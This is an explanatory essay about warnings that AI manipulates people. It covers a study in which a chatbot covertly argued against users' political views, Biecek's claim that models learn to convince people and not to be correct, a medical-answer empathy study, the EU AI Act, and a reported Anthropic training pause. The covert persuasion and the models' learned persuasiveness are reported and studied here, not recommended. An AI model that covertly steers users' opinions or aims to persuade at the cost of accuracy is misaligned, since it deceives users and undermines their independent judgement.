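According to the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's announcement, Dragan also warns that algorithms understand human psychology better than people do and effortlessly manipulate them through social media. This warning combines social media algorithms, which select posts, often by predicting what will hold a user's attention, with chatbots, which write their own arguments and can answer objections.

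Hidden persuasion by a chatbot looks much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is possibly because people rarely raise a particular economic policy with a chatbot, so the chatbot had few chances to argue.

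The stealth experiment is closer to the warning in the announcement, because manipulation usually means influence that people do not notice. Its result counts against the word "effortlessly", but it tested a chatbot on one policy. A feed that decides what someone sees for several hours a day could work differently.

Przemysław Biecek, who directs the Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence at Warsaw University of Technology, also worries about persuasion but, unlike Dragan, argues that models do not truly understand the world. In Science in Poland's *AI ‘hacks our thinking system' to appear correct, warns expert*, he says they learn to convince people instead, which makes them dangerous where mistakes have serious consequences. If he is right, this danger would remain even if Dragan were wrong about machine intelligence.

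According to TubeGraph, the debate with Dukaj covered one such case, blind tests in which AI gave more competent and more empathetic medical answers than doctors. This matches a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to doctors' in 79% of comparisons. The doctors had been replying to strangers on an internet forum, usually in far fewer words, so the study is weak evidence of how they treat patients in person. It does show how easily a machine can sound caring in writing, and people may be more inclined to take advice from something that seems to care about them.

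### Slowing down and regulating AI

It is also hard to find a written statement by Dragan on whether anyone can or should slow AI down. The view that only a catastrophe could stop it is Dukaj's. Dragan's remark in the same debate that extinction is normal for a species is not a position on what governments should do now, though it may sound resigned.

European law already addresses part of the warning about manipulation. Doligalski's lesson plan, written while the EU was still preparing its AI Act, lists systems that the law would ban, including those that manipulate people or vulnerable groups, such as a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. Other systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, would need assessment before sale and throughout their use. Doligalski objects that such rules would set technology back about ten years and drive some of it underground.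 The final Act also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which is closer to the worry about control than the ban on manipulative systems is.

Companies can also slow themselves down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and its methods for making AI behave as intended, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

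Dukaj had considered attempts at delay hopeless, but Anthropic, a leading company, chose to pause even though no catastrophe had occurred. The effect is likely to be small. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the pause, and its decision does not bind its competitors.
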